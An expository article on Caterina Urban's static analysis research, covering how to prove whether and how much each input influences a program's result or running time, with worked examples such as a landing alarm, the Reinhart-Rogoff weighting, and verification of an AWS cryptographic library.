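# Caterina Urban's work on measuring how much each input influences a program or machine learning model

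## The starting point: does a program use an input at all?

Input data usage analysis determines, from the text of a program, which inputs can affect its result. Caterina Urban, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria and the École normale supérieure in Paris, began this work in 2018 with Peter Müller, when both were at ETH Zurich. She later extended it to measure how much each input affects the result, working with Denis Mazzucato, then her doctoral student, and Marco Campion, a postdoctoral researcher in her group from 2023 to 2025.

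The research targets programming errors that produce no error message. A program that skips part of its data, or gives one number far too much weight, still prints an answer, and the answer may look reasonable. Urban and Müller argue in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (2018) that data science is especially prone to such errors because its data pass through long chains of modules that read, filter and merge them. One of their examples is a much-cited economics paper on public debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in which a programming error left some of the data out of the calculation. In the slides for their talk, they say that most such errors occur while data are being prepared for analysis, and they list mislabelled, duplicated, wrongly converted and accidentally unused data as examples. The 2018 paper deals with unused data.

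### Proving facts about code without running it

Testing means running a program on some inputs and looking at the outputs. Static analysis instead computes facts about all possible runs of a program from its code, without running it. No algorithm can always correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program behaves as it should. Urban explains in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (her 2025 habilitation, a senior French research qualification) that static analysis gets around this limit by answering only "yes" or "unknown", using an approximation to reach the "yes".

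Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, is the theory of how to approximate safely. It replaces exact sets of program states with simpler sets that contain them. At the defence of her habilitation, Urban (2025) illustrated the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €27.95 and €4.85, which makes €78.60. A shopper who doesn't want to add up cents can round each price up to the next multiple of €10 and get 10 + 40 + 30 + 10 = €90. If the shopper has €100, the rounded total is within budget, so the true total must be too. If the shopper has only €80, the rounded total is too high and the shopper puts something back, even though they could afford the real bill. This is a false alarm caused purely by the rounding.

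The opposite mistake cannot happen, since rounding up never makes an unaffordable bill look affordable. Similarly, an analysis is sound if its guarantee holds for every run of the program. A sound analysis can still be useless, for example if it always returns "unknown". Most of the skill in designing an analysis is therefore in choosing approximations that are coarse enough to compute but precise enough to settle the question.

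A safe data usage analysis errs by listing too many inputs as possibly used, so any input missing from the list is certainly unused. A programmer hunting for ignored data can therefore trust every report of an unused input, but the analysis may miss some. Somebody who wants to prove that an input has no effect may get the usual kind of false alarm. Urban and Müller suggest, as a possible application, showing that a program does not use gender when deciding whom to hire. An imprecise analysis could leave gender on the "possibly used" list even though the program ignores it.

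### The definition

According to Urban and Müller, a program uses an input if some outcome becomes impossible once that input takes a certain value while the other inputs stay as they were. To write this down, let σ and σ′ stand for runs of the program. Let σ₀ be the state in which a run starts, σ₀(i) the value of input i in that state, and σω the outcome, meaning either the result at the end or the symbol ⊥ if the run never ends. Finally, σ₀ ≡∖i σ′₀ means that two runs start with the same values for every input except possibly i. Then:

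A program uses input i, written **usedᵢ**, if there are a run σ and a value v ≠ σ₀(i) such that every run σ′ that starts with i set to v and all other inputs the same as in σ (σ′₀(i) = v and σ₀ ≡∖i σ′₀) has a different outcome from σ (σ′ω ≠ σω).

A program of three lines shows how this works:

```
hours = input()
rate = input()
print(hours * 20)
```

The programmer meant to multiply by the hourly rate but left in a fixed 20 from an earlier version. With 10 hours and a rate of 25, the program prints 200, and someone who sees only that number has no reason to suspect an error. If we change the hours to 11 and keep the rate, the program prints 220 and cannot print 200, so it uses `hours`. If we change only the rate, the program still prints 200, whatever the new rate is. Changing only the rate has no effect from any other starting run either, so `rate` is unused.

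The definition is based on outcomes becoming impossible, rather than on results simply changing, partly because programs can make random choices. If a program reads x, ignores it and prints the result of a coin toss, two runs that differ only in x may print different things, but so may two runs with the same x. Under the definition x is unused, because heads and tails are both possible whatever its value. If the program instead tosses the coin only when x is 1 and otherwise always prints heads, tails becomes impossible when x is 0, so the program does use x. The definition doesn't take probability into account, so an input that only changed the chance of heads from 50 to 99 percent would still count as unused.

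The other reason is that programs can run forever. Urban and Müller give the example of a program that sets its result to "passed" and then loops forever if the input `english` is false. Every run that finishes gives the same result, so comparing printed results would show no influence. But `english` determines whether the program finishes, and the definition treats non-termination (⊥) as an outcome like any other, so `english` counts as used.

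Many programs make no random choices and always end, which makes the definition much simpler. Each starting state then has exactly one run, so the phrase "for every run σ′" is unnecessary. Such a program uses i if there are two runs σ and σ′ with σ₀ ≡∖i σ′₀ and σω ≠ σ′ω, meaning that changing only that input can change the result. Urban applies this shorter form to neural networks, which are deterministic once trained.

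### Why one run is never enough

One run that divides by zero is enough to show that a program can divide by zero, but determining whether a program uses an input requires comparing runs. For example, we can't tell whether the rate mattered just from the run with 10 hours and a rate of 25 that prints 200. Data usage is therefore a hyperproperty, which is a property of a set of runs rather than of individual runs.

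This causes trouble for abstract interpretation, which normally computes a set of runs larger than the true one and proves the property for the larger set. If no run in the larger set divides by zero, then none in the true set does. Urban and Müller use a small example to show that this inference fails for data usage. Suppose a program reads whether a student passed science and prints whether the student passed overall, and all four combinations of input and result occur. Both results are possible from either input, so `science` is unused. If we remove the runs in which a student passes science but fails overall, an overall fail occurs only after a fail in science, so `science` is used. The extra runs that an approximation adds can therefore hide a real dependency.

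Urban and Müller solve this by sorting the runs into groups before approximating anything, with one group for each possible result and one for the runs that never end. In the pay program, the group that prints 200 contains the runs with 10 hours and every possible rate. The rate takes all its values within the group, so it did not affect the result, whereas the hours take only one value. An input is unused exactly when, with the other inputs fixed, every group that contains any of its possible values contains all of them. The analysis then approximates the collection of groups with a larger one, so a proof that covers every group in the larger collection also covers every group in the true one. Urban and Müller also show that the analysis can discard everything between the start and the outcome of a run without losing precision. It loses precision only at the next step, where this mathematical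 description has to be turned into something a computer can calculate.

### Borrowing from security and compilers

Much of the 2018 paper examines how well dependency-tracing algorithms from other fields can determine whether a program uses an input. It tests them on a faulty program meant to decide whether a student has passed English, mathematics and science. One line should mark the student as failing when `english` is false, but it assigns to `english` instead of to the result. Another should check `science` but checks `math` a second time. The program therefore ignores `english` and `science`, but it uses `math` and another input, `bonus`, which decides the result for students who fail mathematics.

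Researchers in secure information flow try to prove that private data cannot affect what a program makes public, a property called non-interference. If one labels all inputs private and everything else public, a program that always ends satisfies non-interference exactly when it uses none of its inputs. This is too coarse for finding bugs, since a non-interference analysis by Assaf and colleagues shows only that the student program may use at least one input, not which. One could run the analysis separately for each input, but Urban and Müller consider this cumbersome for programs that read a lot of data. The analysis is also unsound for programs that may run forever, and it misses the influence of `english` in the looping example above.

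Another candidate is an analysis that compilers can use to avoid useless work. It goes backwards through a program and marks the variables whose values may still matter. In the version called strongly live variable analysis, a variable matters if it feeds into another variable that matters, or if it appears anywhere other than in an assignment, such as in the condition of an `if`. Applied to the student program, this analysis proves that `science` is unused. It can't show the same for `english`, because `english` appears in a condition, even though nothing that depends on the condition reaches the result. This treatment of conditions is crude, but it keeps the analysis sound for programs that never end, because every variable in a loop condition counts as used.

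Urban and Müller's own analysis also works backwards from the result, but it tracks how deeply each statement is nested inside others and counts a condition as used only if the code it controls uses or changes something that matters. This is enough to prove both `english` and `science` unused, but the guarantee holds only for programs that end. To cover other programs, Urban and Müller propose either treating every variable in a loop condition as used, or running a separate termination analysis and treating those variables as used only for loops that might not end.

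Real data are rarely stored as four separate variables, so the paper combines this analysis with an existing method for dividing arrays into segments. A second example program counts failing grades in a list, but its loop mistakenly starts at position 1 instead of position 0. The analysis splits the list into the first grade, which is unused, and all later grades, which may be used. This result points the programmer almost directly to the faulty line.

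Urban and Müller implemented these analyses in Lyra, an open-source prototype for programs in a limited subset of Python. They demonstrate the method on short examples like those above and report no measurements on larger code, so the 2018 results are mainly theoretical. Others have since used the method. Ferreira's *Towards Automated Checking of Input Data Usage with Facebook Infer* describes a prototype for Infer, a widely used analyser for Java, C, C++ and Objective-C, and reports that the prototype can find errors of this kind.

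With collaborators at Microsoft Research, Urban also applied the definition to data leakage between training and test sets. Developers evaluate a machine learning model on test data that should be independent of its training data, and leakage means that it isn't. A common cause is rescaling a whole table by its smallest and largest values before splitting it into the two sets. As Urban illustrates, changing a single row can then alter both sets. There is no leakage if no input row can affect both, which a static analysis can try to prove from the code that prepares the data.

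### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose somebody repairs the pay program so that it multiplies hours by rate, and then adds a third input, a rounding correction of zero or one cent. An analysis that sorts inputs into used and unused would classify all three as used, even though the hours can change the pay by hundreds of euros and the correction by only a cent. The result would be the same if a coding error multiplied the correction by 100,000. Such an analysis can detect that a program ignores an input, but not that it gives an input the wrong weight.

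In *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) note that existing formal methods only determined whether a program uses an input. Barowy and colleagues had estimated the impact of individual spreadsheet cells, but their statistical method offers no mathematical guarantee, which rules it out for safety-critical software. Mazzucato and his co-authors wanted a guaranteed upper limit on how many different results one input can produce, or on how far apart those results can be.

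## How the 2024 analysis puts a number on influence

Mazzucato and colleagues presented their analysis at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in June 2024. Users can supply their own measure of impact, and the paper defines two. The first, Outcomes, counts the different results that one input can produce while all other inputs stay fixed. The second, Range, is the distance between the largest and smallest of those results. Both use the worst case, which is the highest value across all settings of the other inputs.

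### The formulas

Both measures start from the same set of results. Take a program P, an input i and a starting state s, which gives every input a value. Then let i run through all its possible values while the other inputs keep the values they have in s. The program can reach these results:

Vᵢ(s) = { φ(σω) : σ is a run of P with σ₀ ≡∖i s }

As before, σ₀ and σω are the start and the outcome of a run, and σ₀ ≡∖i s means that the run starts with the same inputs as s, except possibly for i. The function φ turns an outcome into a number. Usually it just reads off the variable the user cares about, but it can also assign +∞ to runs that never end. The two measures are:

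**Outcomesᵢ(P)** = supₛ |Vᵢ(s)|

**Rangeᵢ(P)** = supₛ ( sup Vᵢ(s) − inf Vᵢ(s) )

The bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no element exceeds, so it equals the maximum whenever there is one. The infimum, inf, is the largest number that no element falls below. The subscript s means the supremum is taken over all starting states.

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, Range measures how much each input can change the result. The repaired pay program multiplies hours by rate and adds a correction of zero or one cent. If nobody works more than 40 hours or earns more than €25 an hour, Range is €1,000 for the hours and one cent for the correction. A coding error that multiplies the correction by 100,000 raises its Range to €1,000. Outcomes would not reveal this error, because the correction has two possible values and produces two results either way.

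If a program makes no random choices and always ends, an input i that is unused in Urban and Müller's sense gets the lowest possible scores. All runs that differ only in i have the same outcome, so Vᵢ(s) never contains more than one number. Outcomes is therefore at most 1, and Range is 0 because the largest and smallest results are the same.

This link does not hold for programs that make random choices. A program that only prints the result of a coin toss does not use its input x, but Outcomes for x is 2 because heads and tails are both reachable. The measures include every result that can occur with the other inputs fixed, even if the results differ only by chance.

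### The landing alarm

The paper's running example is a prototype alarm that warns pilots about a risky landing. It reads the angle between the aircraft and the runway, where 1 means good alignment and −4 means poor alignment, and a speed of 1, 2 or 3. From these it computes a risk level between 0 and 3:

```
landing_coeff = abs(angle) + speed
if landing_coeff < 2:
    risk = 0
elif landing_coeff > 5:
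    risk = 3
else:
    risk = floor(landing_coeff) - 2
```

There are only six possible inputs, so we can list every result:

| | speed 1 | speed 2 | speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **angle −4** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **angle 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing only the angle means moving up or down within a column. The columns contain the results {3, 0}, {3, 1} and {3, 2}. Each column has two different results, so Outcomes for the angle is 2. The widest gap is between 0 and 3, so Range is 3.

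Changing only the speed means moving along a row. The top row contains only the result 3, while the bottom row contains 0, 1 and 2, so for the speed, Outcomes is 3 and Range is 2. The speed has more influence than the angle when measured by Outcomes, but less when measured by Range.

Both rankings are valid because Range and Outcomes measure different things. The angle can move the alarm from no danger straight to maximum danger, while the speed moves it through more levels in smaller steps. Range is therefore better for checking whether a faulty angle sensor could hide a serious risk, and Outcomes for checking how many different warnings a single input can trigger.

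Range also depends on how the programmer numbers the results. If the highest risk level were 100 instead of 3, Range for the angle would rise to 100, while Outcomes would still be 2. When the numbers are only labels, such as category codes, the distance between them is meaningless, so only Outcomes makes sense.

Since both measures take the worst case, they don't show how often an input matters. For example, the speed makes no difference when the aircraft is badly aligned, so both its scores come from the aligned approach. Mazzucato and colleagues mention accounting for the distribution of inputs as future work.

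### Working backward from the results

Listing all inputs is hopeless for most programs, and impossible if an input can be any real number. The static analysis works with whole sets of inputs instead and computes an upper bound on the chosen measure. It proceeds as follows:

1. The user divides the possible results into output buckets, which are sets of results that the analysis treats as one. For the alarm, each risk level can have its own bucket.
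2. A backward analysis starts from each bucket and computes a set containing all inputs that can lead to it.
3. The analysis projects away the input under study, which means dropping every restriction on that input and keeping the restrictions on the others.
4. It searches for groups of buckets whose projected regions all overlap with one another.
5. For Outcomes, it returns the number of buckets in the largest group. For Range, it returns the widest span of results that the buckets of any one group cover.

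To see how the second step works, start from the bucket for risk 1. The last line of the program produces this result if `landing_coeff`, rounded down, is 3. The coefficient must then be at least 3 and less than 4. Since it is the sum of the absolute angle and the speed, and the angle is either −4 or 1, the only input that fits is angle 1 with speed 2. If the backward analysis is equally exact for the other buckets, we get:

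| Bucket | Inputs that lead to it | Without the angle | Without the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk 0 | angle 1, speed 1 | speed 1 | angle 1 |
| risk 1 | angle 1, speed 2 | speed 2 | angle 1 |
| risk 2 | angle 1, speed 3 | speed 3 | angle 1 |
| risk 3 | angle −4, speed 1 to 3 | speed 1 to 3 | angle −4 |

Where two projected regions overlap, the program can reach both buckets from the same values of the other inputs. In the third column, speed 2 is in the regions for both risk 1 and risk 3, so changing only the angle at that speed can move the alarm from 1 to 3.

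The region for risk 3 overlaps with each of the other three, but those three don't overlap with each other. The largest overlapping group has two buckets, so Outcomes for the angle is 2. The group with the widest span is risk 0 and risk 3, so Range is 3. In the last column, the regions for risks 0, 1 and 2 all coincide at angle 1, and the region for risk 3 doesn't overlap with them, so Outcomes for the speed is 3 and Range is 2. All four numbers match the exact ones.

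Finding the groups is a standard graph problem. If we draw a node for each bucket and connect two nodes whenever their buckets' regions overlap, we are looking for cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all connected to each other. The analysis finds them with the Bron-Kerbosch algorithm. When regions have irregular shapes, three of them can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. The search would still put those buckets in one group, which can make the bound too high but never too low.

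Imprecision in the backward analysis also raises the bound. Suppose the analysis includes too many inputs for risk 3, allowing any angle from −4 to 1. When the speed is ignored, all four regions now overlap at angle 1, so the bounds for the speed rise to 4 for Outcomes and 3 for Range. Both are still valid upper bounds, but Range no longer distinguishes the speed's influence from the angle's.

A forward analysis would have to split the inputs into parts, compute the results for each part and compare them. Mazzucato and colleagues consider this impractical because one would have to guess which split gives a meaningful answer. The split also must not separate the values of the input under study. If we put angle −4 in one part and angle 1 in another, the angle can't vary within either part, so the analysis misses its influence. A backward analysis derives the regions from the buckets, so nobody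 has to guess them. It also runs only once per bucket, however many inputs the program has, because only the projection and the overlap search depend on the input under study.

### When the bound holds

According to the paper's soundness theorem, the true value of a measure never exceeds the computed bound. If a developer wants an input to change the result by at most k, a bound of k or less therefore proves that the program complies. A bound above k is inconclusive, because the excess may come from imprecision in the analysis.

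The theorem assumes that the backward analysis misses no inputs and that the projection and overlap search miss no overlaps. It also places conditions on the measure and the buckets.

The measure must be monotone, meaning that adding possible runs never lowers it. The backward analysis may include inputs that don't lead to a bucket, and these amount to extra runs. Outcomes and Range are monotone because an additional result never makes the set of results smaller or narrower. The average distance between results wouldn't work because an additional result can lower it. For results 0 and 3 the average distance is 3, but if the analysis adds a spurious result of 2, it falls to 2, which is below the true value. Monotonicity also avoids the difficulty with yes-or-no usage, where extra runs could hide a real dependency.

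The buckets must cover every result the program can produce. If we leave out the bucket for risk 3, the remaining regions in the third column don't overlap. The analysis would then return an Outcomes value of 1 and a Range value of 0 for the angle, as if the angle had no effect on the alarm.

The proof for Outcomes also requires different results to fall into different buckets. Coarse buckets violate this condition. If the alarm has only two buckets, one for risks 0 and 1 and one for risks 2 and 3, the analysis can return at most 2 for any input. But changing the speed can produce three different results, so the computed value is too low to bound the number of results.

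The count is still a correct bound on the number of buckets that an input can reach. In the theory, this means choosing a φ that returns the bucket's index instead of the exact result. If the result varies continuously, no finite set of buckets can keep all results apart, so the counts in most of the paper's experiments are bounds on the number of buckets reached rather than distinct results.

Range is less fragile because it uses the outer edges of the buckets. At angle 1, changing the speed can reach both of the same two buckets, which together span results from 0 to 3. The bound for the speed is therefore 3, which is looser than the true value of 2 but still an upper bound.

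### Why not measure influence in bits?

Security researchers already had a way to quantify how strongly a program's output depends on its inputs, called quantitative information flow. It measures how much an observer can learn about secret inputs from the output, usually in bits. Mazzucato and colleagues say they arrived at Outcomes by trying to adapt one of its measures, min-entropy.

To compute min-entropy, the paper sorts all inputs into classes, one for each result, and takes log₂(number of inputs / number of classes). The alarm has six inputs and four classes, which gives log₂(6/4) ≈ 0.58 bits. This low number means that an observer can usually work out the inputs from the alarm. Risk levels 0, 1 and 2 each correspond to a single input, and only level 3 leaves three possible speeds. But the 0.58 bits measure uncertainty about the angle and the speed together, so they don't show which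 has more influence.

The researchers then treated one input at a time as secret and the rest as public. To study the angle, they ran the alarm at all three speeds and bundled the results. An angle of −4 gives (3, 3, 3) and an angle of 1 gives (0, 1, 2). The two possible angles give two different bundles, so the min-entropy is log₂(2/2) = 0. The three speeds give the bundles (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2), so the min-entropy is log₂(3/3) = 0 again. Both inputs get the same score because each can be fully recovered from its bundle. A single differing entry is enough to identify an input, however little the results otherwise change.

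The researchers finally succeeded when they stopped grouping the results. For each fixed speed, they counted how many results the angle can produce and took the largest count. This gives 2 for the angle and, by the same method, 3 for the speed, which are exactly the Outcomes values.

The new measure also required a different method of computation. Köpf and Rybalchenko had shown how to bound a program's entropy by approximating these classes, but their analysis, adapted to single inputs, would grow exponentially with the number of other inputs. The backward analysis avoids this by describing the other inputs with regions instead of going through their values.

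### Allowing a bounded change

In her habilitation, Urban argues that yes-or-no properties are too strong in several practical settings, where it makes more sense to ask how far a program is from satisfying them. In *Relating Distances and Abstractions*, Campion, Mastroeni and Urban (2025) turn this idea into a general property called partial abstract non-interference, which relaxes the non-interference property from secure information flow.

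Part of the relaxation is older. Abstract non-interference compares properties of the data instead of exact values. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013), a survey of the subject, gives the example of a statement whose result depends on a private variable but is always even. An observer who can see only whether the result is odd or even learns nothing about that variable, so the statement is acceptable. The 2025 paper adds a numerical tolerance, ε. A function f satisfies ε-partial abstract non-interference if, for all inputs x and y:

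δ(η(x), η(y)) = 0 ⇒ δ′(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ ε

Here η extracts the relevant property of an input and ρ the relevant property of a result, while δ and δ′ measure distances between such properties. In words, if η gives the same property for two inputs, the properties ρ gives for their results may differ by at most ε.

A bound on Range is the simplest case. Let η forget input i and keep all the others, let ρ keep the whole result, and let δ′ be the ordinary difference between two numbers. The condition then becomes:

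σ₀ ≡∖i σ′₀ ⇒ |σω − σ′ω| ≤ ε

Urban used this form, with a general distance, in her defence slides. It is the definition of an unused input for deterministic programs that always end, except that the two outcomes may be up to ε apart instead of equal. The largest difference between any two results in Vᵢ(s) is sup Vᵢ(s) − inf Vᵢ(s), so the condition holds exactly when Rangeᵢ(P) ≤ ε. The landing alarm satisfies it with ε = 3 for the angle and ε = 2 for the speed.

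Outcomes doesn't fit this pattern, because the condition compares only two runs at a time. Two runs are enough to show that Range exceeds a limit, but showing that Outcomes exceeds 2 takes three runs with three different results.

The general definition also covers cases that have little to do with single inputs. Campion and colleagues consider a program that subtracts 1 from positive numbers and adds 1 to all others. They apply it to sets of integers and compare only the sizes of the intervals those sets span. The intervals from 1 to 8 and from −5 to 2 both contain eight integers. The program maps the first to the interval from 0 to 7, which also contains eight, and the second to the interval from −4 to 1, which contains six. The difference is never more than two, so the program satisfies the property with ε = 2. If the program may repeat this step any number of times, no finite ε works.

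The 2025 paper is theoretical, and its main theorems link the new property to partial completeness, which limits how much precision a static analysis loses by working with simplified sets. A program that satisfies ε-partial abstract non-interference satisfies partial completeness with the same ε. The reverse holds with 2ε, under stricter conditions on the distances. Existing proof methods for partial completeness can therefore establish the new property in some cases. Campion and colleagues leave a dedicated static analyser to future work.

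## What the analyses found on actual programs

Mazzucato and colleagues implemented their analysis in Impatto, a proof-of-concept tool written in Python. The backward analysis comes from Interproc, an existing abstract interpreter, and describes sets of inputs with linear inequalities. The team tried Impatto on a handful of programs, all short enough to check by hand. Several of the published scores don't agree with the paper's own definitions.

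### One Norwegian year

Besides leaving out data, Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt had a problem with weighting. For years in which a country's debt was between 60 and 90 percent of GDP, they averaged growth within each country and then averaged the results across countries. Norway had only one such year, with growth of 10.2 percent, and it counted as much as all of another country's years in that range. Including Norway raised the overall mean from 2.7 to 3.4 percent.

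The original spreadsheet is not public, so Mazzucato and his co-authors reconstructed a simplified calculation from a critique by Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin and from an online discussion. It has eleven observations from four countries. Each growth rate can lie anywhere between −20 and 20 percent, and the output buckets are one percentage point wide. Since the result is a weighted sum, the exact Range of an observation is its weight times 40. Impatto gave the same score for Outcomes and Range in every case:

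| Observation | Weight | Exact Range | Impatto's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1/4 | 10 | 10 |
| Portugal (each of 3) | 1/12 | 3.33 | 5 |
| US (each of 3) | 1/12 | 3.33 | 3 |
| UK (each of 4) | 1/16 | 2.5 | 2 |

Norway clearly stands out, which matches the exact values. But the Range scores for the US and the UK are too low. Raising one US observation from −20 to 20 raises the US average by 13.33 points and the overall average by 3.33, so a score of 3 cannot be an upper bound. Portugal and the US also get different scores, although their observations play identical roles in the formula.

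Mazzucato and colleagues argue that their analysis would have prevented this error in the original paper. That depends on what the economists intended, since someone who wanted every country to count equally would choose this formula on purpose. The analysis can reveal the weighting, which would be most useful in a calculation as large as the original's 1,175 observations. However, the experiment shows this only for program code with eleven inputs, not for a spreadsheet.

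### Splitting the cost of a holiday

The next program comes from the OpenAI keynote that introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that could write code and run it in the background. In the demonstration, the model calculated one person's share of a trip to Paris with friends. Users of such a system see the answer but not the code, unless they open a separate console. The program computes:

share = lodging / friends + 0.92 × flight

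The factor 0.92 converts dollars to euros. Mazzucato and colleagues assumed that the lodging costs 500 to 2,000 euros, the flight costs 50 to 1,000 dollars, and there are 2 to 10 friends. They used output buckets 100 euros wide, from 90 to 1,900 euros.

The flight's exact Range, the most it can change the share, is 0.92 × 950 = 874 euros. The number of friends has an exact Range of 2,000/2 − 2,000/10 = 800 euros, reached when the lodging costs 2,000 euros. The lodging's is (2,000 − 500)/2 = 750 euros, reached when only two people split it.

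| Input | Exact Range | Impatto's Range | Impatto's Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 874 | 1,709 | 17 |
| friends | 800 | 999 | 9 |
| lodging | 750 | 1,099 | 10 |

These Range scores are above the exact values, but they wrongly rank the lodging ahead of the number of friends. An upper bound can be loose for one input and tight for another, so an input with a higher bound doesn't necessarily have more influence.

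To prove that the flight matters more than the number of friends, one would also need a lower bound on the flight's influence. Changing only the flight price from 50 to 1,000 dollars between two runs of the program changes the share by 874 euros, which provides such a bound. But 874 is less than 999, the upper bound for the number of friends, so the analysis doesn't establish which input matters more.

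Mazzucato and colleagues conclude that the flight has the biggest impact because friends cannot share its cost. The exact values support this only by a narrow margin. If the maximum flight price were 900 dollars instead of 1,000, the flight's Range would fall to 782 euros, and the number of friends would have the biggest impact.

Part of the looseness comes from the buckets. A span of 874 euros can overlap ten of them, so even a perfect backward analysis would give about 1,000 for the flight. The rest of the gap up to 1,709 comes from the backward analysis, which uses linear inequalities and so can only approximate the program's division of one input by another. The team suggests better representations of non-linear relationships as future work.

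The buckets also do not cover every possible result. Two friends with the most expensive lodging and flight would each pay 1,000 + 920 = 1,920 euros, which is above the last bucket. The soundness theorem requires full coverage, so it does not apply to this experiment as described.

### Programs with loops

Mazzucato and colleagues adapted another example from SV-Comp, a competition for software verification tools. Its loop runs as long as x is at least 0. Each round adds 1 to x if y is at most 50 and subtracts 1 from x otherwise, then adds 1 to y. The output is the number of rounds. For non-negative integer starting values of x and y, this is x + 1 if y is greater than 50 and x − 2y + 103 otherwise. The buckets are ten rounds wide up to 500, and one last bucket covers 500 and above.

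Impatto gave x a Range of 499 and y a Range of 99, and the team concluded that the running time depends mainly on x. Both scores are too low. Changing y from 0 to 51 reduces the number of rounds from x + 103 to x + 1, so the exact Range of y is 102. The paper states no upper limit for x, so the exact Range of x is infinite. The conclusion is therefore right, but a low enough limit on x would reverse it. If x could only go up to 100, its Range would be 100, and y would have slightly more influence.

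Two further examples in the paper's appendix show when loops cause problems for the analysis. One program computes 5x + 2y by adding x five times and y twice. Each loop runs a fixed number of times, so the analysis can write out all the rounds, and it correctly finds that x has 2.5 times the impact of y.

In the other program, the number of loop rounds depends on the inputs. Each round replaces x with x + y and y with −y − 1, and the loop stops when x is no longer positive. If both inputs start at 0 or above, the program always returns the original y, so x has no influence on the result. (The paper gives −1 as the result for positive x, which does not match its code.) The backward analysis could not describe this loop precisely, and the scores for both measures were inconclusive.

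### The landing alarm with continuous angles

The original landing alarm had only two possible angles. Mazzucato and colleagues also analysed a version in which the angle can be anything from −4 to 4 and the speed anything from 1 to 3. For this version, Impatto gave the angle and the speed the same scores, including a Range of 3.

The alarm uses the absolute value of the angle, so the highest risk occurs near −4 and 4 but not in between. Linear inequalities can only describe convex regions, which contain every point on the line between any two of their points, so a region that includes both ends of the scale must also include the middle. The regions for all four risk levels therefore overlap, whichever input the analysis projects away.

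Splitting the inputs at angle 0 solves the problem. On each side, the analysis gives the exact Range, 3 for the angle and 2 for the speed. A split can hide the influence of the input it divides, but this one does not, because the alarm treats positive and negative angles alike. However, somebody had to know the program well enough to choose 0, and the backward analysis was meant to avoid that kind of guesswork.

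After the split, Impatto reports Outcomes scores of 3 for the angle and 2 for the speed. By the definition, they should be 4 and 3, because changing the angle at speed 1 can produce all four risk levels, and changing the speed at angle 1 can produce three.

The same difference appears in an appendix program that returns y if x is 0 and −1 otherwise. Changing x can produce two results, but the reported score is 1, which by definition would mean that x has no influence. These errors do not affect the proof of the soundness theorem, which concerns the method rather than the prototype's output, but the affected scores cannot be relied on as guaranteed limits.

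### Measuring influence on running time

An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a program takes to use it. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that such timing attacks can threaten widely used cryptographic methods such as RSA. In *Quantitative Static Timing Analysis* (2024), Mazzucato, Campion and Urban address this problem by applying the Range measure to the total number of iterations of all the program's loops, a proxy for running time, instead of to the program's result. The paper won Mazzucato the Radhia Cousot Best Paper Award at that year's Static Analysis Symposium.

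The main example is a function that adds two large numbers, each stored as a list of 64-bit words. Its inputs include the lengths of the two numbers, m and n, and the length p of the space for the result. Suppose p is 3, m is 2 and n is 1. One loop adds the words that both numbers have, another handles the extra word of the longer number, and a third fills the remaining space. Each loop runs once, making three rounds in total. If m is 0 instead, the loops run zero, one and two times, so the total is still three. The total always equals p, although m and n determine how many rounds each loop runs.

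The team's tool, TimeSec, proves this in three steps:

1. A dependency analysis based on Urban and Müller's 2018 work removes code that cannot affect the number of rounds. In the addition function it removes 33 of 52 lines, including all those that handle the words of the two numbers.
2. A loop bound analysis works backwards through the remaining code and finds linear constraints that link the total number of rounds, N, to the inputs. Here it finds N = p, where p lies between 0 and some limit u.
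3. For each input, TimeSec drops that input from the constraints and computes the largest possible gap between two values of N, with the other inputs held fixed. This is a linear programming problem, for which fast standard methods exist.

Without p, the constraints only require N to lie between 0 and u, so the impact of p is u. Because m does not appear in the constraints, two runs with the same p must have the same N, and the impact of m is 0. Unlike Impatto, TimeSec needs no output buckets.

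The method works well only if the constraints are tight. For example, a loop might count down from r to 0. If the analysis proves only that N is at most r, the constraints allow N to vary even when r is fixed, and every input gets the maximum score. Knowing that r is never negative is enough to prove N = r. TimeSec therefore runs a forward analysis first to collect such facts.

The team also tested TimeSec on 208 SV-Comp programs that are deliberately difficult for termination analysis. The scores depended heavily on the limits placed on the inputs, so a score means little without knowing those limits. In a group of 68 programs, the average finite score was about 6 for inputs from 0 to 10, 50 for inputs up to 100, and 500 for inputs up to 1,000. With no upper limit, inputs mostly scored either zero or infinity.

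### A cryptographic library

The largest test used S2N-Bignum, an Amazon Web Services library of arithmetic routines for cryptography. Its developers designed it so that running time depends on the sizes of the numbers but not on their values. They had formally verified that the routines compute the right results, but for timing they relied on strict coding rules and on measurements, in which running times varied by a few percent with the data. Measurements can cover only some of the possible inputs, so they cannot prove that running time is independent of the values for all of them.

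Mazzucato and colleagues analysed 72 routines totalling 5,984 lines of code. They left out one routine because it calls other functions, which TimeSec does not support. They divided the inputs into numerical values, which may be secret and should not affect timing, and parameters such as sizes, which can safely affect it.

| Type of input | Total | Possible effect on timing | Zero impact |
|---|---|---|---|
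| sizes and other permitted parameters | 93 | 85 | 8 |
| numerical values | 179 | 0 | 179 |
| all inputs | 272 | 85 | 187 |

TimeSec flagged 85 inputs, none of them a numerical value. It also cleared eight of the permitted parameters, including the size of the number in a routine that tests whether a number is even, because only the last digit matters.

This result depends only on whether an impact is zero, so it is close to the yes-or-no question from 2018. It also came mostly from the dependency analysis. According to the team, computing the impacts removed only about 10 percent of the inputs that the dependency analysis had left as possibly relevant. In a separate run without the dependency analysis and the other improvements, TimeSec flagged 266 of the 272 inputs, and the six it cleared all came from programs without loops.

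The proof shows that the numerical values never change the number of loop rounds in the 72 routines. This is a narrower claim than the one in Urban's habilitation defence slides, which call the library "Timing Side-Channel Free". The running time can still depend on the values. If a loop does an extra multiplication whenever a secret bit is 1, the running time may reveal the bit even though the number of rounds stays the same. Some processor instructions also take longer for some values. The developers avoid instructions with known problems, such as division, and turn on a hardware setting for data-independent timing on ARM processors, but TimeSec verifies neither precaution.

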